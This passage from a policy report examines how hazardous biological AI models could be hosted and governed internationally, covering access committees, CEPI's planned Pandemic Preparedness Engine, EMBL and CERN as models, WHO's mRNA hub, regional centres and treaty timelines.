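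Separate committees would also give an impostor more chances. Suppose an enclave holds ten models with similar abilities, each with its own committee, and an impostor has a one-in-five chance of deceiving any one committee. If the committees err independently, the chance that at least one approves him is 89%. Real committees would often be suspicious of the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but still higher than with a single committee. The arrangement would also burden honest researchers, who would have to apply ten times to use all ten models.

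Approval would be better divided between an independent committee and the developer. The committee would decide whether a person and a project were safe, using the same standards for every model. The developer could refuse only on grounds written into the deposit contract, such as a breach of the licence, and the applicant could appeal. If the developer had promised access as a shared benefit, it should not be able to refuse for commercial reasons.

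Two other features would need changing. The archive lets approved users download the files, whereas an enclave would keep the weights inside. Deleting a dataset when nobody answers emails protects patients' privacy, but deleting a model could interrupt work on an outbreak, so the deposit contract should name a substitute committee in case the developer goes bankrupt or loses interest.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

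CEPI is trying to build something much closer to a host for biological AI. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine would bring together data and software for work ranging from tracking outbreaks to seeking vaccine approval. Wahome, in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, expects the first training data to come from hundreds of studies of high-risk viruses, including coronaviruses and the families of the Ebola and Lassa viruses. A researcher facing a new virus could ask the engine which vaccine targets looked most promising.

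CEPI wants the Engine to be "agentic", meaning that it could plan and carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. This would make it more useful but harder to supervise, because each step might look harmless to a reviewer who did not see what the whole series would lead to.

Carter and Olsen explain that the Engine's tiered checks would limit who can use riskier tools and also protect human genomes, companies' designs and data covered by international sharing agreements. If the pathogen-sharing annex takes effect, its terms could become another reason to restrict a dataset. CEPI also plans to keep data on separate computers, much as the Africa Group's federated model would, so that someone who broke into one would not get everything.

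An automated "biosecurity agent" would monitor users' activity and the Engine's own. It could check far more activity than human reviewers. But it might miss harmful new proteins, for the reason Feldman and colleagues give, and a mistake could affect every user at once. Human reviewers should still handle the riskiest requests.

CEPI has recently begun working with RAND, the American research institute, to list ways someone might misuse the Engine and decide which protections matter most. It is writing the access rules with Sentinel Bio, an American philanthropy. CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* stresses that they are writing these rules before the Engine operates. This is sensible, given that the BioHub opened before anyone had written a contract for companies.

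Participants at a Nairobi workshop that CEPI and WHO's regional office for Africa held in March 2026 wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances and representative, transparent bodies to oversee them. Carter and Olsen also want CEPI to set clear, objective criteria in advance. These aims partly conflict, since criteria flexible enough to fit local circumstances give reviewers more room for favouritism.

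Because CEPI funds research, it can already impose conditions on its grantees without a treaty. CEPI (2026) warns them that it may ask outside experts to evaluate risky tools and may require managed access. It has no such power over developers who don't need its money.

Most of the Engine does not exist yet, and Carter and Olsen expect the details of its security layers to change. CEPI is still working out how to govern the platform. CEPI's five-year strategy from 2027 depends on an appeal to governments, philanthropies and other partners for $2.5 billion, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. An enclave that depended on such appeals could be well funded for five years and then run short of money.

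CEPI's partners would probably get the best access. Users who need the Engine's full range would have "a close relationship with CEPI" and sign contracts with it. A scientist who has never worked with CEPI might be far from having either when an outbreak starts in her town. CEPI's commitment to equitable access would help her more if it included a set number of reserved places.

Wahome also co-authored the virus study that EMBL-EBI published openly in September, so CEPI seems to favour open release for predicted structures and controlled access for more capable tools, much as the NTI framework recommends. Carter helped write both that framework and CEPI's plan.

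### ICGEB and the comparison with CERN

The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) would reassure developing countries more than EMBL could. It is an intergovernmental organisation that grew out of a United Nations project in the 1980s, and most of its members are developing countries. It has laboratories in Trieste in Italy, New Delhi in India and Cape Town in South Africa, where it does research and trains scientists from its member states.

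Hosting an enclave would be new for ICGEB. Its experience is mainly in laboratory biology and training, and it has nothing like EMBL-EBI's computing operation. It might be more useful as a source of reviewers. Scientists who have trained and worked with researchers in dozens of developing countries could often tell whether an unfamiliar hospital was genuine, which would help applicants that institutional checks tend to exclude.

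People who want an international AI laboratory cite CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva, more often than EMBL. But EMBL shows that CERN's legal form can work for biology. *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (Europhysics News, 1973) reported that governments signed EMBL's treaty at CERN and modelled it on CERN's convention. The members share the cost, each has a vote, and scientists from many countries use the facilities.

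CERN is a poor model for hazardous AI in other ways too. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members could agree to both because particle physicists had little to hide and governments saw little military use for their experiments. An enclave would exist because some results were too dangerous to publish, and its members' defence ministries would want to know what it contained.

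CERN also brought countries together around machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. A country that leaves CERN loses the use of its particle collider because it can't take a copy. A biological AI model is far cheaper to build, companies already own some of the best ones, and a member could leave with a copy, so an AI enclave would have much less of the shared need that holds CERN together.

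Even CERN has limited its openness for political reasons, ending its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. An organisation with limited membership can take such a step more easily than WHO can, which would please governments worried about hostile users but alarm those that might be excluded themselves.

### Do small clubs decide and pay more easily?

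Supporters of a small organisation expect it to decide faster and raise money more easily than a universal one. Critics reply that countries left outside will not trust or obey it. The table below compares WHO, EMBL and CEPI as examples of the three legal forms.

| | WHO | EMBL | CEPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every state | 29 states; others can become associates | Governments, charities and other funders |
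| Voting | One vote per state | One vote per state, but large payers acting together can block the budget | A board decides; governments have no automatic vote |
| Funding | Mostly earmarked gifts | Regular contributions are the largest source | Appeals for each strategy period |
| Computing skill | Little practice at guarding sensitive models | Very large open databases and a restricted archive for human data | An AI platform in early development |
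| Standing with developing countries | Strong, because they form most of the membership | Weak among governments, though their scientists use its data | Mixed, because CEPI consults and funds them but gives their governments little formal power |

The claim about money is largely right. EMBL's members accept commitments lasting several years and provide a much larger share of its income than WHO's members provide through dues. These EMBL members are mostly rich, get services their scientists use every day and have some control over the budget. WHO could copy that control over the budget only by giving its richest members more power, which developing countries would probably reject.

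The claim about decisions holds only for routine business, which EMBL can settle by majority. Its Council can also vote in writing with 14 days' notice (EMBL, 2025). But changing the scientific programme or starting formal cooperation with a non-member state requires the agreement of every member voting, and a change to the treaty requires acceptance by every member. WHO's members can adopt a new treaty with a two-thirds vote. A small organisation could therefore be slower than WHO to take on hazardous new work, even though it is quick at work it already does.

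EMBL has no authority over countries outside it, as critics note, but it needs that authority less to run an enclave than to set global rules, because any host can bind its users by contract, wherever they live. EMBL could not make a non-member country stop its laboratories from publishing a similar model, but WHO would struggle to do that too.

Lack of trust is a bigger problem. Scientists in 190 countries use the AlphaFold database without worrying about EMBL's membership, because none of them are refused access and there are almost no conditions on using it. If EMBL-EBI started refusing people, they would want to know who had made the rules. Council sessions are closed to the public unless the Council decides otherwise, and the minutes are confidential, so a government outside EMBL could have trouble finding out why an access rule had changed.

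EMBL has one advantage with the United States, which does not belong to EMBL or, in its own view, to WHO. American companies already work with EMBL-EBI, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided 15% of EMBL's external grants in 2025, or about €11 million. These ties might make it easier to bring American models into an enclave, but they could also bring American conditions, such as the NIH rule that bars institutions in six countries from NIH's restricted data.

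Several organisations could share the work. EMBL-EBI could store the model weights and run the computers, CEPI could pay for places for scientists from poorer countries, and an independent committee with members from every WHO region could approve users. ICGEB could nominate some of the reviewers. Developers would get a technically competent host, and no single organisation could both write the rules and choose who benefits from them.

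Suppose the committee approves a virologist in Ghana to use a British company's model under this arrangement, but EMBL-EBI's security staff believe that someone else is using her account. They should be able to freeze it at once, as the EGA can after a breach, and the committee should then have a few days to decide whether to restore her access. Without such a deadline, the security staff could overrule the committee by never reopening the account.

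If the company later asked EMBL to admit only users from member states, Ghana would have no vote on the request. The deposit contract could require the committee's consent for any such change. But if Ghana wanted a formal agreement with EMBL to guarantee its scientists' access, a single vote against it on the Council would block it.

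## Regional centres and the mRNA vaccine programme as ways to share capacity

Ghana would depend less on EMBL's consent if West Africa could run its own enclave. Rich countries and international bodies can share technology in three ways. They can provide a product, such as vaccine doses or a model's answers; give access to a facility, as when an enclave admits a foreign scientist; or teach others to build and run a facility themselves. A supplier can stop the first two at any time. Skills are much harder to take back, but they take years to teach, and the recipient has to keep paying to run the facility.

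WHO has been attempting the third kind since 2021 through its programme for messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making part of a virus. WHO has not applied the programme to AI, so any lesson for enclaves is an inference.

### A vaccine hub in Cape Town

In April 2021, WHO invited companies to host a hub that would develop mRNA technology and teach it to manufacturers in poorer countries. It chose a South African group made up of the Cape Town biotechnology company Afrigen, the partly government-owned vaccine producer Biovac, and the South African Medical Research Council. WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme* lists 14 more partners, from Argentina to Vietnam. WHO leads the programme with the Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, which handles funding, contracts and intellectual property.

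Usually the company that invented a product teaches one other company to make it. The makers of the first mRNA vaccines did not share their know-how with the hub, so Afrigen worked from public information. Its vaccine, AfriVac 2121, has the same mRNA sequence and fatty ingredients as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, as far as these are public, but Afrigen designed its own manufacturing process, according to Medicines Patent Pool. The hub chose COVID-19 because it wanted a proven product to compare its own with, and no other disease then had an approved mRNA vaccine.

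Afrigen developed the process at laboratory scale, and Biovac has been adapting it for a factory. The other partners receive documents, training and practical demonstrations, so they don't each have to develop the process themselves. They can choose how much to take on, from the smallest package, which lets them make enough material for early clinical trials, to the largest, which covers a COVID-19 vaccine made in ten-litre batches.

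Under the programme's terms, inventors at the hub keep their intellectual property but let the manufacturing partners use it free of charge. A partner that improves the technology must share the improvement with the others. If a partner obtains an outside company's technology for a product based on the platform, it must make reasonable efforts to license that technology to the programme. The Medicines Patent Pool maps the relevant patents, but it does not guarantee that a partner may legally sell what it makes, and each partner has to check the patents in its own country. A manufacturer could therefore learn to make the product and still face a patent claim at home.

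VaccineNation's *Study of mRNA transfer programme hub finds weaknesses* summarises an academic study from September 2024 that compared the programme with ordinary drug companies. The study found the programme better at sharing knowledge but otherwise "in line with the status quo".

### Four demonstrations and no vaccine

Afrigen has given 13 partners an intensive three-week course. In May 2026 it also met the standard for good manufacturing practice, which a plant needs to make medicines for people. Afrigen (2026) says the certificate covers material for phase I and II trials, so it does not yet allow the company to supply vaccines to the public.

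Setting up the process in a partner's own plant has been slower. By October 2026 the programme had completed four technology transfer demonstrations, with three more due by the end of the year and six by mid-2027. The Guardian Nigeria's *WHO, others plan mRNA vaccine production facilities in 10 countries by 2030* gives an earlier schedule in which every partner would demonstrate the technology by December 2026, but at best about half will have done so by then. allAfrica's *Kenya Launches Technology Transfer Project to Boost Local Vaccine Production* reports that Kenya launched its project only this year. Even a partner that has completed a demonstration may still be far from regular production.

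AfriVac 2121 did well in animal studies, but the programme has stopped its clinical development, and none of the programme's own vaccines appears to have reached human trials. Falling demand for COVID-19 vaccines was probably a large part of the reason. *Sustainability is the Focus of WHO's mRNA Vaccine Programme* (Cullinan, 2024) reports that when the partners met in Cape Town in November 2024, they were already looking for other products that could keep them in business. The process used for AfriVac 2121 should also suit vaccines against other diseases. Partners and universities are working on tuberculosis, HIV and pandemic influenza, among others, though much of this research is at an early stage.

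The programme's cost is harder to establish. The June edition of Medicines Patent Pool's *mRNA Technology Transfer Programme* (2024) lists $81 million for activities from 2021 to 2024. In November, Medicines Patent Pool reported a total of $123 million, 73% of it for the South African group. Both figures appear to be the amount the work required, not the amount spent.

The programme has supplied no vaccines so far. It has done better at spreading skills, since South Africa now has a certified mRNA plant and companies on several continents have staff who know the process. Whether those skills last depends on the second phase.

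The programme launched that phase in Brussels in October 2025. Medicines Patent Pool (2025) describes a plan for self-sustaining production in at least ten countries, with up to 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic. The phase was to run from 2026 to 2030 but now starts in 2027. It will put more effort into finding products to make, partly by licensing vaccines that others have developed. Drew Weissman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on mRNA, promised that the University of Pennsylvania would license all its vaccines and treatments to poorer countries.

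WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool are seeking €25 million in aid for coordination and support over the four years, and have not said they have secured it. That is about €6 million a year, close to the estimated cost of one small enclave. Developing the vaccines themselves would need separate funding.

### Training centres and regional BioHubs

A plant also needs trained workers. South Korea has hosted a global training hub for WHO since 2022, and WHO (2026) reports that the hub has taught nearly 4,000 people from 79 countries to make vaccines and other biological products. In April 2026, WHO added seven regional centres in Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Ireland, Senegal and South Africa, which together cover all six WHO regions.

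The seven institutions are well established, and two have close ties to the mRNA programme. Senegal's Institut Pasteur de Dakar is a partner, and Fiocruz runs Brazil's partner institute. CSIR, the South African centre, already leads a training network with five neighbouring countries. But the seven are new as a group, and when they met in Geneva in June, they were still discussing how to govern their network. WHO had asked applicants for a business plan covering roughly their first two years, according to GEN's *WHO seeks expressions of interest to join as regional biomanufacturing training center*. This suggests WHO expected them to find much of the money themselves.

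The regional BioHub facilities are still a plan, though WHO reports that during the pilot several governments asked about hosting one. Each would hold samples for its own region and serve as the first point of exchange in a pandemic. Some might specialise in particular pathogens.

The closest regional effort for AI concerns data. In October 2026, WHO's Berlin hub announced a five-year strategy that includes secure digital systems for sharing and analysing health data, according to WAM's *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026). The strategy also includes support for "responsible adoption of artificial intelligence". WHO has not yet built these systems or said that they would hold hazardous models.

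### Three designs for regional AI capacity

An international host could divide its work among WHO's six regions in several ways. The three hypothetical designs below differ mainly in where the hazardous weights are kept.

| Design | Gain in fairness | Gain in skill | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional offices vet and train users for one central enclave | Applicants deal with people who know their institutions | Scientists learn to use the models, but only central staff learn to run them | No extra copies; more people who could approve an impostor |
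| Each region runs an enclave with its own copy | No single host state can cut everyone off | Regional staff learn to do the whole job | Six copies and six sets of staff |
| Regional centres run low-risk models only | Easy access for most work; hazardous models stay elsewhere | Regional staff learn to run the computers and support users | Little, unless someone retrains an open model on hazardous data |

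The first design would be the quickest to set up. An office in Dakar could phone a provincial hospital, interview an applicant in French and teach her to prepare a request that reviewers can approve. It could also vouch for researchers whose own institutions have no oversight staff. The main danger is impostors seeking out the most lenient office. For the riskiest models, the central enclave should repeat the identity check and compare how often each office's approvals turn out to be mistaken.

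But the region would still depend on the central enclave. If the host state stopped admitting scientists from West Africa, the users trained by the Dakar office could no longer use it. Of the three kinds of sharing, this design offers better access to someone else's facility.

The second design is closest to what the mRNA programme attempted. However, sharing copies of the weights is much riskier than sharing Afrigen's documents, which are of little use without a plant, materials and months of practice.

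If each site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in any year, the chance of a loss within ten years is about 10% with one site and, if the sites fail independently, about 45% with six. The extra sites would add less risk than this if one flaw in shared software could expose them all, but they could add more if new teams are less secure than an experienced one. Six enclaves the size of the one estimated earlier would also employ about 132 people instead of 22, giving an intelligence service more people to recruit.

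Two enclaves in different regions would give much of the protection against a hostile host state, with a ten-year risk of about 18% on the same assumptions. But most regions would still have no enclave, and the choice of the second site would also be politically contested.

Under the third design, regional centres would hold models that developers already release openly, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weights. Most biological models are already open. Scientists could use them every day without much vetting, and the centre's staff would learn to manage the computers, install new models and help users. A centre should still ask about the data behind any large training job, because a user could retrain an open model on viral data, as Black and colleagues did with Evo 2.

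This design also lets staff learn to run an enclave without a dangerous model inside it. A centre could practise isolation, logging and output checks on a low-risk model as if it were hazardous, and outside testers could try to steal it. Afrigen's partners can start with the small package before moving to factory scale, and a regional centre could likewise qualify to hold a restricted model by passing such tests. The central enclave could write one set of procedures for all the centres and lend them its engineers. Sinergium, the Argentine partner in the mRNA programme, reported that hosting a technical lead from Afrigen had saved it time and money.

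Regional centres that host only low-risk models may lack the ones their region wants in an outbreak. If a new virus appeared in Kenya and the best model for predicting its spread was restricted, the regional centre would have to send its scientists to the central enclave to use it. A country refused access could also build its own version from public information, as Afrigen did with its vaccine. That would make the country more independent, but its model might have weaker safeguards than the one in the enclave.

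The host should therefore begin with the first and third designs together. Regional offices could open within months, while regional centres gained experience on models that would do little harm if mishandled. Copies of a hazardous model should go only to a centre that has passed its tests, and only if the benefit of a second site outweighs the added risk of theft.

### The problem of idle capacity

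A regional centre could have too little to do once it is built and staffed. Skilled people would then leave, equipment would age, and the centre would not be ready for an emergency. Africa's vaccine makers have already had this problem. Aspen, a South African company outside the mRNA programme, suspended its COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing in 2022 because it could not get enough orders, according to Daily Dispatch's *Home-grown vaccines a leap closer* (2026). The continent uses more than a billion vaccine doses a year, so overall demand was high, but buyers had not committed to ordering from that factory. The Medicines Patent Pool itself warns that its partners' new plants could end up underused.

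The reply is that funders can create steady demand if they plan for it. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a ten-year, $1.2 billion scheme that rewards African manufacturers for vaccines that find buyers. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reported in July that Gavi expected to make the first payments later that year. Aspen and the African Union's health agency have discussed multi-year purchase commitments but had no binding agreement as of May.

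Biovac is counting on a product with steady demand. WSB Radio's *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* reports that its planned factory could make about 150 million doses a year, including 30 to 40 million of a cholera vaccine that Biovac hopes to produce from late 2028. Cholera kills thousands of people in Africa every year, so the need is unlikely to disappear. Making the vaccine would keep the company and its quality-control staff busy, but it does not use mRNA, so the mRNA team would need its own products to stay in practice.

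The objection is strongest against regional enclaves for hazardous models. If the 60 users in the earlier estimate were spread evenly over six sites, each site would have ten users and about 30 hours of output checking a week. That is less than a full-time job for one reviewer, but each site would need at least two to cover holidays and illness. Neither would see many difficult cases. Processors also go out of date much faster than a vaccine plant. The sites could share a pool of reviewers, but each region would then have less independence than it wanted.

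Regional centres for low-risk models would be easier to keep in use between epidemics, because scientists could use them to study tuberculosis, drug resistance or crop diseases. A funder could pay a centre a fixed sum for staying ready and a further amount for the work its users complete, as Gavi's scheme pays for vaccines that are sold. Twice a year, the centre could run an exercise with an invented virus, in which staff vet new applicants and check results by a deadline.

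## Treaty time against the pace of biological AI

Regional centres could start practising on low-risk models fairly soon. But an international host for hazardous models would need a founding agreement, which WHO's members often take years to reach. Developers of biological AI have sometimes replaced a model within a year, so a critic could argue that a treaty on these models would be out of date before it took effect.

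### How long governments have taken

| Process | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Indonesia stops sending H5N1 viruses, end of 2006 | Assembly adopts the PIP Framework, May 2011 | About 4 years 5 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | Assembly sets up a negotiating body, December 2021 | Assembly adopts the treaty, May 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
| Pathogen-sharing annex, first deadline | Treaty adopted, May 2025 | May 2026 (missed) | 1 year |
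| Pathogen-sharing annex, current deadline | Treaty adopted, May 2025 | May 2027 | 2 years |
| Entry into force | Annex adopted | 30 days after the sixtieth ratification | Unknown |
| BioHub | WHO announces it, November 2020 or January 2021 | WHO and Switzerland sign a memorandum, 24 May 2021 | 6 or 4 months |

*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia resumed some sharing of its viruses in September 2007, before the first period ended, although the dispute over vaccines remained unresolved.

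Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement missed a deadline in May 2024, according to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes how the talks ended the following April. After a session of more than 24 hours, the only remaining disagreement was whether companies should share technology voluntarily. Negotiators settled it four days later with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". By then they had moved the details of pathogen sharing into an annex.

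Members gave themselves a year to negotiate that annex. *The negotiations on the Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing System* (Munoz Tellez and Velasquez, 2025) found that there was still no draft text in September 2025. In May 2026 the Assembly moved the deadline to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if members finished early (WHO, 2026). Members have since scheduled more talks for January to March 2027, so a special session in 2026 now looks very unlikely.

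Adopting the annex would only open the treaty for signature. Greenup and Morich warn that getting 60 ratifications could take years. If ratification took two years from May 2027, the treaty would enter into force in about June 2029, seven and a half years after governments decided to negotiate. Its members might not hold their first conference until mid-2030, since the treaty allows a year after entry into force ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

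The BioHub was much quicker. WHO's sources give different start dates for it. A release reprinted by Saudi Gazette (2021) dates the announcement to November 2020, while WHO's report on the pilot gives January 2021. Counting from either date, WHO and Switzerland reached their agreement within about half a year. But only two parties had to sign it, and it left out the terms for companies.

### What biological AI did in the meantime

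Forecasts of AI progress often rely on the length of the software tasks a model can complete, which is a poor measure for biology because code can be tested in seconds, whereas a virologist may wait days for cells to grow. The events below are a better guide, but they measure different things and do not form a single trend.

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Researchers present Evo, a genome model trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA | A new model |
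| June 2024 | Developers announce ESM3 and a working fluorescent protein designed with it | A new model and a laboratory test |
| February 2025 | Researchers release Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters | A new model |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology | A developer's precaution |
| September 2025 | Researchers report working bacteriophage genomes designed with Evo models | A laboratory test |
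| February 2026 | Researchers publish a randomised trial of chatbots with 153 novices | A laboratory test of people |
| June 2026 | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 has not crossed its CB-2 threshold | A developer's assessment |

Evo 2 came out a year after Evo and was trained on about 30 times as much data. Seven months later, researchers had used the two models to generate working virus genomes. All three models in the table came out while governments were still negotiating the Pandemic Agreement.

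The record shows rapid progress in designing biological sequences, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the danger to people is growing. Training a model on 30 times as much data does not make it 30 times as dangerous. Much of the new data came from plants, animals and other organisms that Evo had not covered, not from the viruses that infect them, and the working genomes were for viruses that infect only bacteria.

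### Do chatbots help novices in the laboratory?

The randomised trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested the danger more directly. In the summer of 2025, novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI chatbots, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

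These percentages amount to four people against five. So few people finished that the study's main comparison could not have detected a moderate benefit from AI. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

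The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show what later models could do, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial also tested beginners using general-purpose chatbots, whereas an enclave would hold specialised models that are most useful to people who already have laboratory skills.

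Developers' own decisions are harder to interpret. OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2.

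Companies made these judgements about their own general-purpose models, using thresholds they wrote themselves. The judgements still matter to the argument about speed, because a company can assess a model before releasing it. An international host would need to decide about as quickly, or developers would release their models without waiting for it.

### What would go out of date

If governments decided in May 2027 to negotiate a treaty on hosting biological AI, and the talks took as long as those on the Pandemic Agreement, they would adopt the treaty in October 2030, and ratification would still have to follow. If developers continued to release a major genome model every year, three would appear during the talks. That pace is based on only one interval between two models, which is weak evidence, but even at half the pace, a list of models written at the start would be out of date by the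 end.

The arguments about who pays and who must sign a contract have lasted much longer. Indonesia complained in 2007 that others profited from its viruses while it depended on their goodwill. In July 2026 it told the working group, on behalf of the Group for Equity, that benefit-sharing could not wait until users "happen to feel generous after the fact", according to Third World Network. The complaint had hardly changed in 19 years, despite enormous changes in genetic sequencing and vaccine technology. A treaty that settled who pays for an enclave, who may be refused and who is responsible for a leak would probably still be useful after developers had replaced every model in the enclave.

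Technical definitions become outdated faster. The influenza contracts cover physical samples but not sequences, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains, and the Assembly took eight years to close even part of that gap. An AI treaty that defined hazardous models by their size or today's training methods could develop a similar gap.

Delay also creates a problem for AI that it does not create for vaccines. Governments that agree late on sharing vaccines can still apply the terms to the next vaccine. If a developer publishes the weights of a hazardous model while governments are negotiating, no later treaty can retrieve them. The critic is therefore right that a treaty should not be the only protection, even though much of its content could outlast the models.

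### Updating a list without reopening the treaty

Governments could put the rules that change slowly in a treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to amend. The Pandemic Agreement already has two procedures for this.

An ordinary amendment is slow. Its text must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties try for consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the amendment by a three-quarters majority of those voting. It takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of all the parties have formally accepted it, and binds only those that accepted it. If the treaty had 60 parties, 40 governments would have to complete their own approval procedures before the change took effect for anyone.

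For annexes of a "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative nature", the parties may choose a faster procedure. Once they adopt a change, it takes effect after six months, without ratification, for every party that has not rejected it in writing.

If an AI treaty copied this procedure for its list of hazardous models, adding a new type of model would take at least a year, which is the interval between Evo and Evo 2. After an expert panel identified the new type, the secretariat would circulate an amendment in January, the parties would adopt it in July, and it would take effect the following January. If the panel missed the deadline for the July meeting, the change would have to wait for the next one. A special meeting would need the support of a third of the parties.

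A faster amendment procedure is therefore not enough if the annex names individual models. The annex should instead contain criteria, such as what a model can predict about viruses that infect people, and let the panel apply them to each new model within weeks. The parties would then need the one-year procedure only when the criteria became outdated.

Governments might also disagree about whether a change was technical. If adding a type of model to the list obliged its developer to pay or to refuse certain users, the developer's government could insist on the ordinary procedure. Negotiators of the pathogen-sharing annex have had a similar dispute over their list of pathogens, because obligations depend on what is listed.

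Most changes to the pathogen-sharing annex would probably need the ordinary procedure, since the annex creates duties as well as technical rules. Cullinan reports that WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators in November that they "do not need to design a perfect system for all time". He wanted a system they could strengthen with experience. That is sensible advice, but countries have reason to be careful about accepting weak terms now, because they would need many other governments' consent to strengthen them later.

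### Are the talks slow because of procedure or conflict?

If poor procedure caused most of the delay, governments could negotiate an AI treaty faster than they have negotiated on pathogens. Some of the delay was clearly procedural, since the annex talks spent their first months without a text. In July 2026, Colombia proposed letting members adopt the annex by vote. Brazil proposed marking passages as provisionally agreed once a majority supported them, instead of waiting for every member's support. Third World Network reports that neither proposal won enough support and that the EU opposed both.

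But faster procedures would not have removed the disagreement over contracts, and many governments seem willing to wait for an answer they can accept. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, pointed out in July that the annex talks had lasted less than a year and that other health agreements had taken considerably longer. Indonesia said that month, "History will not remember how quickly we finished." In September, some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

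These governments are partly defending their bargaining position, because developing countries lose leverage once others have the pathogens and data. The conflict of interests is still real, and it would exist in talks on AI too. Countries without their own hazardous models would want guaranteed access, and those that have them would want the power to refuse it. Better procedures might shorten the talks by months, but probably not by years.

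### Starting before the treaty

A voluntary host could begin work while governments negotiate. A state with a secure computing centre could sign a memorandum with WHO or another body, a few developers could deposit models under contract, and the host could admit its first users under provisional rules. Judging by the BioHub, the memorandum might take about six months.

The objection to a quick start is that it only postpones the hard questions, and the BioHub is a fair test of that. According to Covington's *WHO Launches Global BioHub for Pathogen Sharing* (2021), WHO planned to have its two non-commercial contracts ready by the end of 2021 and to add commercial terms from 2022. The non-commercial side worked much as planned. The commercial contract had to wait for the treaty talks, and if governments meet their May 2027 deadline, the terms it depends on will be agreed about five years after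 WHO had hoped to start using the contract.

The objection therefore holds for the commercial terms, because the BioHub found no way around a conflict that governments had not resolved. But a limited service was still better than waiting for the treaty, which would not have resolved the conflict any sooner and would have left laboratories without a shared source of coronavirus variants and, later, MERS virus.

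It is harder to tell whether a quick start weakens the side that wants stronger terms. Indonesia said in July that some countries had suggested leaving the contracts and the rules for laboratories and databases until after the annex was adopted. The Group for Equity wants every part of the system to start at the same time, because users who already had the data would have less reason to accept obligations. The BioHub provides no evidence on this concern, because it never let companies have the viruses.

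An AI host could make the problem worse by giving companies new outbreak data for training before anyone had agreed on payment, because the countries that supplied the data could not take back what the models had learned. A voluntary host should therefore begin with security rather than an exchange of benefits. It could store developers' existing models, check users and let approved scientists work on the models. It could withhold newly supplied data from companies until the supplying country had agreed to terms in a treaty or a separate contract.

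Commercial users might still be able to start on provisional terms by paying a fixed fee into an account, where the money would stay until governments decided how to divide it. Vaccine companies could then use a model in an emergency without waiting for that decision. This would not satisfy a country that wanted vaccine doses, and the nearly empty Cali Fund suggests that the fee would have to be a condition of access rather than voluntary.

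The treaty talks also kept the BioHub from handling mpox in 2022, and talks on AI could likewise stop a voluntary host from accepting a new kind of model. The host's founding documents should therefore let it add models while talks continue. They should also specify that nothing the host does commits a government to a position in those talks.

Voluntary arrangements are also easier to abandon. Under the Pandemic Agreement, a country cannot give notice to leave until two years after the treaty takes effect for it, and it must then wait another year to leave. A scientist planning a three-year project would trust a host state bound by a similar rule more than one that could end its support at short notice. An interim host could offer some of that security by requiring a year's notice of withdrawal and keeping a funded plan for moving or destroying the weights.

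It should also have an end date, since the temporary permission to keep smallpox virus has lasted decades. Five years would be long enough to gain experience and to hold talks as long as those on the Pandemic Agreement. If governments had not agreed on a treaty by then, the participants would have to vote to continue, after an independent review of whom the host had admitted, whom it had refused and what had gone wrong.
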